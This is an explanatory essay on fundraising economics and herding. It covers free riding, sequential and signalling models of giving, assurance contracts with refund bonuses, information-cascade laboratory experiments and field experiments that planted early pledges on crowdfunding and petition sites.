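Anyone can use published findings, including funders who refused to pay for them. Economists call such findings a public good. The assumption that people who decline get nothing is therefore the one that fits research worst.

### When one gift makes the next smaller

When people can benefit without paying, each has a reason to leave the cost to others. This is called free riding, and it can make a visible gift discourage later ones. The effect can be calculated using the model in *The informational value of sequential fundraising* (Vesterlund, 2002). Suppose two donors have $900 each, and each one's satisfaction is the square root of the money they keep plus the square root of the total given to a worthwhile project. Each donor's best gift is then half the difference between $900 and the other's gift. A donor gives $450 if the other gives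 nothing, and 50 cents less for each dollar the other gives, which is called crowding out. If they give at the same time, both give $300 and the project gets $600.

If the first donor's gift is public and she cannot add to it later, her best choice is to give nothing, because the second donor will then give $450. Making her gift public therefore cuts the project's total from $600 to $450. Varian (1994), as summarised by Vesterlund, showed that donations are largest when donors don't know what others have given. This result holds only if the first donor cannot give again. If she can, the total is $600 whether or not her gift is public.

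Neither version explains why fundraisers are eager to announce gifts. Vesterlund quotes the chairman of Johns Hopkins University's trustees as saying that "fundamentally we are all followers". She also cites a 1984 study of a 20-hour telethon, which raised $771 an hour when presenters read out donors' names and amounts, and $412 or less when they did not. But the organisers often departed from the planned schedule, and read out more pledges in the last three hours because they thought the announcements were working.

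### When an announced gift raises the total

Vesterlund's explanation is that donors don't know whether a project is worthwhile. In her model, it is equally likely to be worthwhile or useless, and the first donor can pay to find out which. The second donor sees the first donor's gift but not what the investigation found. A first donor who hasn't investigated still wants the second to give more, so they have a reason to pretend to have good news. A donor who really has good news therefore has to give more than an uninformed donor would be willing to give to keep up the pretence.

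If each donor has $900 and all projects publish their first gifts, an informed donor gives about $386 to a worthwhile project. The second donor infers from this gift that the project is worthwhile and gives about $257.

| What the donors know | Total for a worthwhile project | Total for a useless project |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knows the quality | $200 | $200 |
| Both know the quality from the start | $600 | $0 |
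| The first investigates and the second sees the gift | about $643 | $0 |

The project raises more than it would if everyone had known its quality from the start. Crowding out still happens, since the second donor gives less than the $300 they would have given if both donors had known the quality. But they give more than the $100 they would have given with no information about it. An early gift can therefore increase later gifts while partly crowding them out. A study that measures only the overall change will understate both effects.

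The second donor never investigates, even when Vesterlund's model lets both donors do so. Both gifts therefore rest on one investigation, as in the costly version of the basic model. This does no harm here, because investigating always reveals the truth. If the first donor could be wrong, the large gift would pass the mistake on to the second donor.

If investigating costs more than about $170 in this example, neither donor investigates, and worthwhile and useless projects each get $200. If it costs less than about $45, a less favourable outcome is also possible, in which the people running worthwhile projects hide the first gifts. The first donor still investigates, but the second gives nothing, and a worthwhile project receives less than $450.

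Visible gifts can raise the total even if nobody learns anything about the project's quality. *On sequential and simultaneous contributions under incomplete information* (2011) explains that early donors who don't know how much later donors value a project are more cautious about leaving the cost to them, so the total can be higher when people give in sequence than when they give at the same time.

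### Why funders wait

So far, everyone has had a fixed turn, but real funders can often wait for someone else to pay, as in "funder chicken". Suppose a study costs $10,000, is worth $20,000 to each of several similar funders, and needs only one of them to pay. All of them wait until just before the deadline, then decide without knowing what the others will do. Each will risk not paying only if someone else is likely enough to pay. Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma, and adding potential funders makes it more likely that nobody pays. With two funders, each holds back half the time, so the study gets no money 25% of the time. With ten, each holds back about 93% of the time, and the study gets no money 46% of the time.

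People who want to learn from others also have a reason to wait. Liu (2020) argues in *A Theory of Collective Investment with Application to Venture Funding* that when an investment needs only one person's money and will still be available later, going first is never an advantage. Everyone can learn by waiting, so nobody gives the others information by investing first.

Needing other people's money can solve this problem. In Liu's example, a venture needs two of three investors. Investors with a good signal will invest straight away. Those with a moderate signal want to know that another investor has a good one, and those with a bad signal want to know that two others do. An investor with a good signal gains by pledging early, because a moderate investor who sees the pledge may join. The most confident investors therefore go first and the others wait.

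Cong and Xiao reach a similar result when funders can wait. In one possible outcome, funders with good signals pledge at the first opportunity and those with bad signals wait until the end, so waiting reveals a bad signal. In Liu's model, funders with moderate signals wait too. A page with no pledges is therefore weaker evidence against the project if visitors believe that many funders would join once somebody else had started.

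Liu tested the theory on nearly all Kickstarter projects from February 2012 to February 2016. Successful campaigns raised an average of $3,939 in the first half of their funding period, compared with $710 for unsuccessful ones. Most successful campaigns raised more in the second half than in the first, while 75% of unsuccessful ones raised less. This pattern fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because given the same start, a campaign that raises more later is more likely to reach its goal. Successful campaigns would therefore tend to have stronger second halves even if backers ignored one another.

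Better-informed funders may also choose to go first when there is no threshold. *After You* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2003) studies donors who choose when to give, only some of whom know the project's value. Either everyone gives at the same time, or the informed donors give first and the others imitate them. Giving in sequence raises more money because the informed donors take into account that others will follow.

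Delay is most likely to leave a project unfunded when funders are equally well informed, any one of them could pay, and they lose little by waiting. Projects have a better chance when one funder clearly knows or cares more than the rest, or when the work will lose much of its value if it starts late.

### Paying people to pledge

An assurance contract, such as an all-or-nothing campaign, is an agreement to contribute only if enough other people do. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains its strengths and weaknesses with a village that needs a dike to hold back a flood. Villagers may refuse to help because they fear wasting their effort if too few others join, or because they hope the others will build it without them.

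The table shows what one villager gains under different rules. The first three rows use Tabarrok's figures, and the last adds a bonus of 10 as an illustration.

| Rule | Others refuse: villager refuses / joins | Others join: villager refuses / joins |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 / −100 | 950 / 900 |
| Work starts only if enough people join | 0 / 0 | 950 / 900 |
| Work starts only if everyone joins | 0 / 0 | 0 / 900 |
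| Same, with a bonus for joining if the plan fails | 0 / 10 | 0 / 900 |

If work starts only when enough people join, villagers need not fear wasted effort, but each still does better by leaving the work to others. Starting only if everyone joins removes that temptation too. But villagers who expect someone to refuse have nothing to gain by joining. If joining takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, they will stay at home and the plan will fail as they expected.

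Tabarrok's solution is to promise everyone who joins a payment if the plan fails. A villager who expects failure should join to get the payment, and one who expects success should join to get the dike. So everyone joins, and the organiser never has to pay. Tabarrok calls this a dominant assurance contract, and later work calls the payment a refund bonus.

The guarantee depends on the organiser knowing how much people value the project. Tabarrok also considers a large group whose values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The organiser does best by requiring about half of them to join, and the project then goes ahead only half the time. In another example, with 100 people whose values are close together, the project goes ahead over 99% of the time. A post on the forum LessWrong, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, is sceptical that these contracts can raise much money,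 because it is usually hard to identify many people who value the project enough. This is a serious limitation for speculative research, because funders may not know how much they value it.

Refund bonuses have helped in laboratory experiments. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) found that offering them only to early contributors worked as well as offering them to everyone. The success rate was 44% without a bonus and 61% and 67% in two versions with one, according to a correction in the comments on *alex tabarrok advocates for crowdfunding systems with refund*. Bonuses also helped in an experiment where several owners had to agree to a sale and each could gain more by holding out while the others sold. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports that, in the second half of the sessions, enough owners agreed nearly twice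 as often when there was a bonus.

A bonus may also signal a project's quality. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2025), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more willing to offer one because they are less likely to have to pay it. This works only if applicants have a fair idea of how good their projects are and enough money to cover the bonus. A researcher who is applying because they have no money would need someone else to guarantee it.

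But a bonus can make pledges less informative. Someone who thinks a proposal is weak and expects the campaign to fail can pledge just to collect the bonus. Later visitors who see only the running total would mistake that pledge for support.

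## Laboratory and online experiments: do people follow others too much or too little?

On a funding platform, outsiders see a gift but not what the giver privately thought of the project. In the laboratory, economists give each participant a private signal, so they can tell when someone copies others against that signal and whether copying was a mistake.

### Guessing the urn

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the basic cascade model into a game for groups of six students. The experimenters picked one of two urns at random. Urn A held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", while urn B held one "a" and two "b"s. Each student in turn drew a ball, looked at it in private, put it back and guessed which urn was in use. A correct guess earned $2. The others learned the guess but never saw the ball.

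Each ball is a private signal that is right two-thirds of the time. As in the basic model, if the first two students guess A, everyone after them should also guess A, whichever ball they draw.

In 56 rounds of this version, the earlier guesses favoured one urn strongly enough to make copying the best choice. Cascades formed in 41 of these rounds (73%). Some cascades settled on the wrong urn because the first balls drawn were misleading. With signals this accurate, the basic model implies that one cascade in five should be wrong.

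The students earned nothing for agreeing with each other and had no careers to protect, so they most likely copied others because they drew sensible conclusions from the earlier guesses. But in the other 15 rounds, the expected cascade did not form. Later researchers asked whether people generally trust their own signals too much.

### How much people trust their own signal

A player whose signal conflicts with the earlier guesses should copy those guesses whenever the signal is more likely to be wrong than right. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments to test whether people do this. Real players make mistakes, so their guesses may be less informative than the theory assumes. Weizsäcker therefore used the data to work out when copying was the better choice. Among players who had seen the same earlier guesses and had the same signal, he counted how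 often that signal was wrong. When copying was the better choice, most players didn't copy. The average player gave up their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) replied in a comment that Weizsäcker's method exaggerates this stubbornness. Few players face exactly the same situation, so a run of unlucky draws can make copying look like the best choice in the data, even though no player could have known that. In four versions of the game, the method implied that the first player, who had nobody to copy, should have guessed against their own signal. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also simulated players who judge the evidence correctly but sometimes make the wrong choice by accident. In one simulation, these players copied 88% of the time when copying was the better choice, but Weizsäcker's method estimated 61%.

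They then repeated the analysis using the true accuracy of the signals. Their data covered 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people and overlapped with Weizsäcker's by about 95%.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Players who chose correctly when copying paid | 44% | 60% |
| How likely a signal had to be wrong before half the players dropped it | 68% | 61% |

Players made the right choice 92% of the time when their own signal was the better guide. When copying others was best, they earned 87% of what they could have, compared with 93% when it was not. So people in these experiments follow others too little, but they lose a modest share of their potential earnings as a result.

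As in the basic model, giving one's own signal too much weight also helps whoever comes next. People seem to do this mainly when they disagree with the crowd. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by De Filippis and co-authors (2022) that found it only when people's signals conflicted with what others had done. By the same logic, a regrantor who has found a flaw in a popular proposal may well act on it, but one who has not looked for flaws has no such signal to overweight.

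### When other people's choices help

Agranov and colleagues also ran their own experiment to test whether seeing earlier choices helps people who already have all the evidence. Their 606 participants at two American universities tried to identify an urn from draws that pointed to the correct urn 60% of the time. Each game had 20 rounds, in each of which participants guessed and then received a new draw. They earned $20 if their guess in one randomly selected round was correct and $5 if it was not. In one version, groups of eight saw all the draws, and in another they also saw everyone's past guesses. The guesses added no information about the urn, so perfect reasoners would have done equally well in both versions.

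Participants who could see others' guesses as well as the draws were right about 5% more often. They relied on the guesses mainly in close cases. When the two colours had come up almost equally often, 79% of them chose the colour that was ahead, compared with 73% of those who saw only the draws. When the evidence was strong, they mostly followed it whatever the others did. Agranov and colleagues suggest that participants benefited because others had already added up the evidence. People make different counting mistakes, so a majority can correct an individual's error.

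An earlier gift could similarly help a regrantor who had misread an unclear proposal. However, the experiment compared only 82 people in three sessions without the guesses to 152 in eight sessions with them. The experimenters also showed participants all the evidence in a table for free, whereas funders may stop reading proposals once someone else has given.

Other versions hid most of the draws. Participants who saw their own draws and other people's guesses did better after 13 rounds than those who saw only their own draws did after 20. But they learned no faster in groups of eight than in groups of four. When all the draws were public, by contrast, the larger groups were right about 10% more often. Agranov and colleagues also cite an experiment with pairs by Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2020), in which seeing a partner's choices made no significant difference. A longer list of backers may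 therefore teach later funders little unless the backers also publish what they found.

### When people count the same evidence twice

Some people also treat copied choices as new evidence, as Eyster and Rabin's model assumes. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2015) asked each participant to estimate the sum of their own signal and those of everyone before them. When participants moved one at a time, they only had to add their own signal to the previous person's answer, and three-quarters did. The others failed to allow for the overlap between earlier answers, which led to too much imitation and slightly worse results.

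The task is harder when four people move at once. Suppose the first four each have a signal of +1, and each enters 1. The next four each have a signal of −1, so each adds this to the first group's total of 4 and enters 3. The eight signals add up to zero, but the eight entries add up to 16. The third group has to notice that each 3 includes the first group's signals, and subtract the extra copies. According to Agranov and colleagues, participants rarely made this kind of correction. They would have done much better by relying only on their own signals.

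The same funder could make both mistakes, counting Hubinger's judgement of Hoogland's project more than once and putting too much weight on their own doubts about it.

### Pledging despite a bad signal

In models of all-or-nothing thresholds, people with bad signals may pledge anyway because they pay only if enough others pledge too. Amir, Hoter and Koren (2025), in *Strategic Behavior in Crowdfunding*, tested this without showing anyone a public history. They recruited 1,368 people online, 168 of them for a pilot. Each participant in the main experiment drew a ball from an urn in which either 55% or 85% of the balls were the same colour. Some participants then voted on which colour was most common, and the majority decided for the group.

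Other participants chose whether to invest in a colour that the experimenters had assigned to their group. If enough members invested, the investors doubled their stake when the colour was right and lost it when the colour was wrong. If too few did, they kept their money. Groups had five or 25 members, and the threshold was 50% or 80%. Each person started with tokens worth about three pence and could invest a fifth of them.

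Voters followed their own signal about 87% of the time, but people in the crowdfunding version did so only 49% of the time. Most of the difference came from people with bad signals. In groups of five with a 50% threshold, about 87% of people with bad signals invested anyway when signals were weak, and about 94% did when signals were accurate. When the threshold was raised to 80%, the share of people with good signals who declined to invest rose from 3% to about 10%, although the theory predicts that they would become less cautious.

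Amir and colleagues think people with bad signals invested because they were relying on others to stop bad projects. That may explain some of the investing, but the model behind the experiment predicts much less. For a large group with a 50% threshold, it predicts that about 9% of people with bad signals will invest when signals are weak, and 41% when they are accurate. If nearly everyone invests, the group is almost certain to reach the threshold, so the threshold protects nobody. Someone with a bad signal that is 85% accurate will then lose their stake 85% of the time. Many people may have preferred taking part to sitting out, since they risked little more than half a penny.

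For groups of five with signals that are right 55% of the time, Amir and colleagues calculate that crowdfunding gets the right result about 50% of the time and voting 57–59%. These figures don't support the suggestion in their conclusion that crowdfunding may beat simple voting when signals are weak. The table shows how often the actual groups were right.

| Signal accuracy | Group size | Voting | Crowdfunding, 50% threshold | Crowdfunding, 80% threshold |
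|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5 | 75% | 40% | 50% |
| 55% | 25 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 85% | 5 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 85% | 25 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Crowdfunding matched voting in only one case. In seven of the eight crowdfunding conditions, every group that faced a bad project funded it. Crowdfunding was right about half the time mainly because about half the projects were good. Each figure for the larger groups comes from only four groups.

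None of this was herding, since nobody could see what anyone else had done.

### Choosing between two campaigns

*Rational Herding in Reward-Based Crowdfunding* (Comeig, Mesa-Vázquez and colleagues, 2020) tested whether seeing earlier pledges changes people's choices. The experimenters asked 847 online workers in the United States and India to put $15 of pretend money into one of two travel books, judging only by the covers. At first, 35.4% chose Book A. The experimenters then told everyone that Book A already had 35 backers and Book B had four, and asked them to choose again. Book A's share rose to 62.7%, as 280 people switched to it and 49 switched away.

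American participants received $0.50 for taking part and another $0.15 for each successful book they backed. Indian participants received about half as much. A book succeeded if its backers, including the early ones, equalled 70% of the number of participants. People therefore earned the bonus by predicting what others would choose, and Book A's lead made it the safer choice whether or not it was the better book.

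Comeig and colleagues conclude that the herding was rational. They tested this by checking whether Book A's share rose by 25 to 50 percentage points, a range they had set themselves, but people who merely liked to conform could have produced a rise of that size. The experiment also had no comparison group that chose twice without learning anything new, so some people might have switched anyway.

The same participants chose between two cookery books with 30 early backers each. They then saw reviews in which two backers disliked Book C and one expert liked it, while Book D's reviews were the reverse. The share of participants choosing Book C fell from 59.4% to 39.3%. Comeig and colleagues take this to mean that backers' opinions matter more than experts'. But each book had two reviews from backers and one from an expert, and the bonus rewarded participants for knowing what other backers would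 like. The preference for Book D was also much clearer in the United States than in India, where participants split almost evenly.

People may also react to the pattern of earlier gifts. Dambanemuya, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Words*, tested this in two experiments with online workers who had used crowdfunding sites. The choices were hypothetical, and participants received about $3 whatever they chose. The 444 people who completed the first experiment saw one project with two possible lists of four gifts, each totaling $400. One list was uneven, such as $100, $10, $40 and $250, with three of the gifts arriving in quick succession. The other was more regular, such as $85, $100, $120 and $95.

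Participants chose the uneven list 56.5% of the time. Some said they would feel less embarrassed about a small gift if others had also given little. Others preferred the regular list because similar amounts suggested that people agreed on the project's merit. The experiment can't separate the effect of the amounts from that of the timing, because the two varied together.

In the second experiment, 576 people saw two lists that belonged to different but very similar projects. They chose the project with uneven gifts 52.4% of the time, which differs from 50% by an amount that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.259). Most said they chose based on the descriptions, although these were almost equally appealing. The effect is too small to support Dambanemuya and colleagues' inference that the gifts influenced people without their realising it.

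These two studies show that people respond to earlier gifts. Because participants had no private signal with a known accuracy, the studies can't show whether they ignored good evidence of their own.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Laboratory experiments can separate information cascades from other kinds of herding. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) asked participants, before they saw their signal, how strong it would have to be to change their choice. A participant in a cascade would answer that no signal was strong enough, while a participant outside one might make the same choice as everyone before them but still name a signal that would have changed their mind.

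Expertise is harder to reproduce in an experiment. One cascade experiment, described in *Information Cascades*, used financial market professionals, but even they can't know more about an urn than they learn from the rules and the draws. Participants also usually know exactly how accurate a signal is, while funders have to guess how much Hubinger knows about a project. So funders could copy him too readily even if they would reason perfectly about urns.

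Players in these games are also usually anonymous, and the experimenter knows the right answer from the start. Regrantors give under their own names and may wait years to find out whether a project was worthwhile, so they get little chance to learn whose gifts are worth following. Most of the experiments also hand players their private signals, so nobody is tempted to copy others to avoid the work of investigating. Experiments on live platforms involve real donors and real projects, but the researchers don't know what each donor privately believed.

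## Experiments that planted early money on live platforms

Projects that receive early gifts usually go on to receive more, but this can happen without later funders copying anyone. In the earlier example, half of all proposals are good, and each funder backs 80% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones without seeing what others did. A second funder will back 68% of the proposals the first one backed, but only 32% of those the first one declined.

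Suppose a coin toss decides which proposals get the first gift. About half the proposals in each group are then good, and a second funder who ignores the gift will back 50% of both groups. Any difference too large to be chance must come from the gift. The coin toss also rules out founders' friends as an explanation, because founders who get the gift have no more friends on average than those who don't. But the difference doesn't show whether visitors take the gift as a sign of quality or respond for another reason, such as the campaign being closer to its goal.

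### One gift to an empty page

Arnout van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil planted early successes on four websites for *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014). On Kickstarter, they picked 200 new projects that had no funding yet, chose 100 at random and gave each of those a percentage of its funding goal.

Of the 100 projects that received a gift from the experimenters, 70% later received a pledge from someone else, compared with 39% of the 100 that received no gift. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large in groups of this size. Projects with a gift later received an average of 2.49 pledges from others, compared with 1.11 for those without.

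The planted gift seems to have worked mainly by helping projects attract a first outside pledge. Projects that attracted any outside pledges averaged about 2.8 without a gift and 3.6 with one. If the gift had only increased the number of projects that attracted a pledge, the average across all projects would still have risen to about 2.0, nearly two-thirds of the full increase. But few campaigns would reach their all-or-nothing threshold with two or three pledges, so the extra pledges may have funded few extra projects.

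The results on two of the other sites were similar. On Epinions, the experimenters rated some of 305 new product reviews "very helpful". Two weeks later those reviews had an average of 14.9 positive ratings from other people, compared with 11.4 for the rest. On Wikipedia, they gave awards to some of 521 very productive editors. Over the next month, those editors received more awards from fellow editors than the rest did. On Change.org, a petition site, they added 12 signatures to 100 of 200 petitions. Those petitions gained slightly more signatures than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance.

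*Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* reports that the ratio between the lucky and unlucky groups stayed mostly stable over time. The ratio would have kept growing if success had reinforced itself without limit.

### Four gifts instead of one

The experimenters then tested whether larger initial funding works better, using Kickstarter projects with goals of up to $5,000. One group got nothing, another got 1% of the goal from one donor, and a third got 4% from four donors who each gave 1%. Outside pledges later came to 32% of the projects with no gift, 74% of those with one gift and 87% of those with four. The difference between no gift and one gift was statistically significant, but the difference between one and four was not.

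Two of the researchers drew practical advice from this. Kang said in a press release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), that help need not be big or costly because "it's the initial boost that matters". Van de Rijt suggested in a Stony Brook University announcement that philanthropists might achieve more by making small first donations to many groups than by making a large donation to one.

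The evidence for this advice is thin. Quartz reported that the two experiments used nearly 300 Kickstarter campaigns in total, which leaves only about 30 for each of the three groups. With so few, the data fit anything from a slight disadvantage for four gifts to an advantage of over 30 percentage points. The share of projects that attracted nobody fell from 26% with one gift to 13% with four. But most projects with one gift attracted somebody, so this measure left little room for improvement. The amount of money that followed would have been a better test. The number of donors and the total given also changed together, so the experiment can't show whether four people giving 1% each do more good than one person giving 4%.

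The advice also depends on where the extra pledges came from. A visitor who backed a project that had received a gift might otherwise have backed a different one. The experiment compared projects and didn't measure whether Kickstarter as a whole raised more money. If the gifts mostly moved pledges between projects, a philanthropist who spread small gifts across all of them would attract little extra money.

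Early gifts might also lose their effect if people knew that someone was handing them out to everybody. Van de Rijt and his co-authors foresaw a related problem with companies selling early support to people who hope to attract more. Crosetto and Regner (2018) found no evidence that other backers followed when creators on Startnext pledged to their own campaigns, though they studied platform records and did not run an experiment.

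### Adding signatures to petitions

Because the result on Change.org was unclear, Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) ran a larger test, reported in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*. They wrote 400 petitions, each asking a US state government to raise taxes on the rich, and varied the state, the tax and the argument. Volunteers who supported the petitions gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures at launch.

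This design isolates the effect of the displayed total better than the Kickstarter experiments did. Change.org promotes popular petitions, but 59 signatures were too few to trigger promotion. The experimenters also controlled who signed first, so petitions with more early signatures did not start with more people who might share them with friends.

Petitions that started with five signatures gained an average of 0.47 more signatures, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81, or about one extra signature for every 150 planted. These figures leave out anyone who signed more than one petition. When the researchers included repeat signers, one of whom had signed 321 of the 400 petitions, the averages were 4.13 and 4.49, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

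Van de Rijt and colleagues conclude that the effect is too small to matter much, even for far more popular petitions. This assumes that a more popular petition would gain the same number of extra signatures. But the increase from 0.47 to 0.81 is over 70%, and if that percentage held for popular petitions, the effect would be large. The experiment can't settle this, because hardly anyone wanted to sign these petitions.

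The experiment also can't show what a first signature does, because every petition began with at least five. Visitors also had less to learn from other people than funders do. Signing is free, and most people can decide whether they favour a tax on millionaires without knowing how many others do. A funder who is unsure whether a research plan is technically sound has more reason to care who else has backed it.

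### Seed money for a research centre

In Vesterlund's model, an announced gift can raise more money by persuading later donors that a project is worthwhile. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested the effect of announced money in a real fundraising appeal. They wrote to 3,000 well-off households in Florida on behalf of a new environmental policy centre at a university. They asked each group of 500 households to help buy a $3,000 computer, and told them that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price. At each percentage, they also promised one of the two groups a refund if the appeal fell short. The table combines the groups with and without refunds, so each row covers 1,000 households.

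| Money already raised | Still needed per computer | Households that gave | Average gift | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | 3.7% | $16 | $581 |
| 33% | $2,000 | 6.4% | $26 | $1,668 |
| 67% | $1,000 | 8.2% | $40 | $3,260 |

Here the size of the early money clearly mattered. Each extra dollar brought in just under 80 cents of new gifts, both from 10% to 33% of the goal and from 33% to 67%, with no sign that larger sums did less per dollar. It is therefore risky to conclude from the Kickstarter follow-up that the first gift matters but its size hardly does. The planted pledges there never exceeded 4% of the goal, whereas a single regrantor may cover a third or more of what a project needs.

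However, more seed money also left less to raise, so donors may have cared about reaching the goal and not about who had already given. The seed money worked about as well with a refund for failed appeals as without one, which suggests that donors weren't mainly afraid of wasting money on a failed appeal. List and Lucking-Reiley suggest that donors may have taken a larger sum as a sign of quality or as a hint about how much to give. The gifts fit the second idea quite well. As the seed money rose from 10% to 67%, the number of gifts under $10 fell from 21 to six, even though more than twice as many people gave.

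Donors were not clearly copying other donors in either case. The letters said only that the centre had "already obtained funds", and List and Lucking-Reiley interpret the money as a sign of the university's own commitment. Seed money from a university that wants the project is weaker evidence of quality than a gift from an independent funder.

The refund had a smaller effect, raising total gifts by 21%. The increase came from larger gifts, as the share of households that gave hardly changed. But two of the three groups with a refund missed their target, and the centre had to return their cheques. It kept $1,775 from the groups with refunds and $2,492 from those without. A project that can use partial funding may therefore raise less money with a refund, even if the refund attracts larger gifts.

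### Telling donors what others gave

Experimenters can also change what donors know about earlier gifts without giving anything themselves. In *Follow the crowd* (2020), a crowdfunding experiment with a sample of 24,070, donors who learned what others had donated gave 17% more on average. The information had no effect on the share of people who gave. The effect on gift size was largest at the beginning of campaigns.

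*Joining the Crowd* (Van Teunenbroek and Bekkers, 2017) appears to be an earlier, more detailed analysis of the same experiment. Half the visitors to Voordekunst, a Dutch crowdfunding site for the arts, saw a message saying that donors on the site gave an average of €82. In this analysis, 6.9% of them donated, compared with 7.4% of the other visitors. Donors who saw the message gave an average of €106, compared with €100 for those who didn't, a difference that could have been due to chance. The site raised roughly €7.30 per visitor with the message and €7.40 without it.

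Before collecting any data, Van Teunenbroek and Bekkers had also predicted that the message would work best in the middle of a campaign, once friends and family had finished giving. They found instead that it worked best at the beginning, a result that needs confirmation from another experiment.

The message gave an average for the whole site, so it contained no information about any particular project's quality. If it increased gifts, it probably did so by changing people's idea of a normal amount. Donors seem to care where the figure comes from. In *Don't Tell Me What to Do, Tell Me Who to Follow!*, a field experiment in a protected area, visitors adjusted their donations to match what others had given. But when the experimenters suggested an amount, those who gave contributed less than donors who had seen no figure.

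Van Teunenbroek and Bekkers report on experiments with American public radio donors that point to two limits. Hearing about a $600 gift raised donations by 14%, but hearing about a $1,000 gift had no effect. In an earlier experiment, hearing about another donor's gift increased contributions, but not among people renewing their support. Those donors may already have decided how much the station was worth to them. Regrantors who know a field well could be similarly hard to influence, although they choose between projects rather than renewing the same small gift each year.

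### Copying the colour of a shirt

In *Non-rational herding in reward-based crowdfunding*, Comeig-Ramírez, Ramírez-López and Portilla-Salas (2023) tried to separate simple imitation from the wish to back a campaign that will succeed. They used a Spanish singer's campaign, which sought €2,000 for a recording. Backers could choose a white or a black shirt at the same price, so the colour made no difference to the campaign's chances. The researchers chose white by coin toss and ordered 12 white shirts in the first three days. Other backers could see how many people had ordered each colour.

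Later backers chose 45 white shirts and 25 black ones. Comeig-Ramírez and colleagues take this as proof of non-rational herding, but perhaps more people like white shirts. They ran only one campaign and had no comparison group without planted orders. A convincing version would use many campaigns and plant orders for black shirts in half of them. Even then, someone who copies a colour because the choice hardly matters might think carefully about whether to fund the project.

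### Whether a small gift can put people off

If donors use earlier gifts to decide how much to give, a very small gift could reduce later funding. Zaggl and Block (2019) asked whether this happens in *Do small funding amounts lead to reverse herding?*, challenging the usual view that earlier pledges can only encourage later ones. A lone $5 pledge might suggest that the donor wasn't impressed, or it might make $5 seem like enough.

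Research on charitable giving supports the second reason. Croson and Shang (2008), as summarised by van Teunenbroek and Bekkers, found that people cut their gifts by 26% when they heard of a gift smaller than the one they had planned, but raised them by only 10% when they heard of a larger one. Martin and Randal (2008) put money in a transparent donation box at an art gallery. Donors gave an average of $2.39 when the box held a few $50 notes and $1.69 when it held many 50-cent coins. List and Lucking-Reiley wondered whether announcing 10% in seed money might work less well for their centre than announcing none, because 10% could look so small, but they couldn't test this without a group that had no seed money.

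Other evidence, however, suggests that small early contributions can attract backers. In the Kickstarter follow-up, a gift of 1% was worth at most $50, yet it more than doubled the share of projects that attracted another contributor. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *The Small Predicts Large Effect in Crowdfunding*, combined platform data with five experiments and found that people were more likely to back a new project when most early contributions were small.

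These findings may be compatible, because a small gift could make the next person more likely to give but lead them to give less. Whether the project gains depends on which effect is larger. Suppose ten visitors in a hundred would each give $50 to an empty page, for a total of $500. If a small first gift raises the number of donors to 15 but lowers their average gift by 26%, to $37, the project receives $555. If it attracts only two extra donors, the total falls to $444. The harm is therefore most likely where people were going to give anyway. A regrantor with little money left can at least explain why the grant is small, as Hubinger did on Manifund, so that it doesn't look like a poor verdict on the project.

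### Why a response to a planted gift isn't proof of a cascade

A funder can respond strongly to someone else's gift and still use all of their own evidence. Suppose signals are right 60% of the time, as in the basic model, but visitors give only if they think a project has at least a 65% chance of being good. On an empty page, even a visitor with a good signal declines, because the chance is only 60%. Suppose an experimenter then plants a gift, and visitors assume it came from someone with a good signal. The chance rises to 69% for a visitor with a good signal, who gives, and to 50% for one with a bad signal, who declines.

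A planted gift can cause every later gift without starting an information cascade, as long as visitors with bad private signals about a project still decline to give. Both this kind of influence and a cascade would raise the share of projects that get funded, so the Kickstarter experimenters couldn't tell them apart without knowing visitors' private signals.

If the gift helped good projects more than weak ones, that would be some evidence against an approval cascade, in which it would help both equally. In this example, the gift leads 60% of a good project's visitors to give, but only 40% of a weak project's. Experimenters could look for this difference by asking independent experts to rate all the projects before any money is planted. The ratings would have to capture what visitors could notice about a project, and comparing the effect at different levels of quality would take far more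 than 200 projects.

It is just as hard to tell whether copying led people to fund worse projects. The experimenters chose at random which projects got a gift, so those projects were about as good on average as the others. Some mediocre projects probably got ahead of better ones because they happened to receive a gift, but gifts may also have rescued good projects that nobody wanted to back first. On Epinions, the experimenters had picked only reviews they considered very helpful, so their experiment could hardly show bad reviews beating good ones.

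The projects that received planted gifts were picked at random, but later donors had no way to know that. Ordinary first gifts come from people who chose the project, often for good reasons. National Geographic's report on the 2014 experiments pointed out that early advantages may ordinarily go to the better projects, in which case later support would magnify real differences in quality. Following early backers could therefore improve people's choices in general and still mislead them in an experiment. To find out whether it misleads them, researchers would have to track funded projects with and without planted gifts long enough to see which delivered what they had promised.

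## What the records of crowdfunding platforms show

Platform records cover far more decisions than any experiment in which researchers plant early contributions. *Understanding (Ir)rational Herding Online* (Dambanemuya, Wachs and Horvát, 2023), for example, uses over 3.5 million contributions to loans on Prosper, an American lending site. But projects on these platforms do not receive early money at random, so a researcher with only the records can easily mistake the lasting appeal of good projects for copying.

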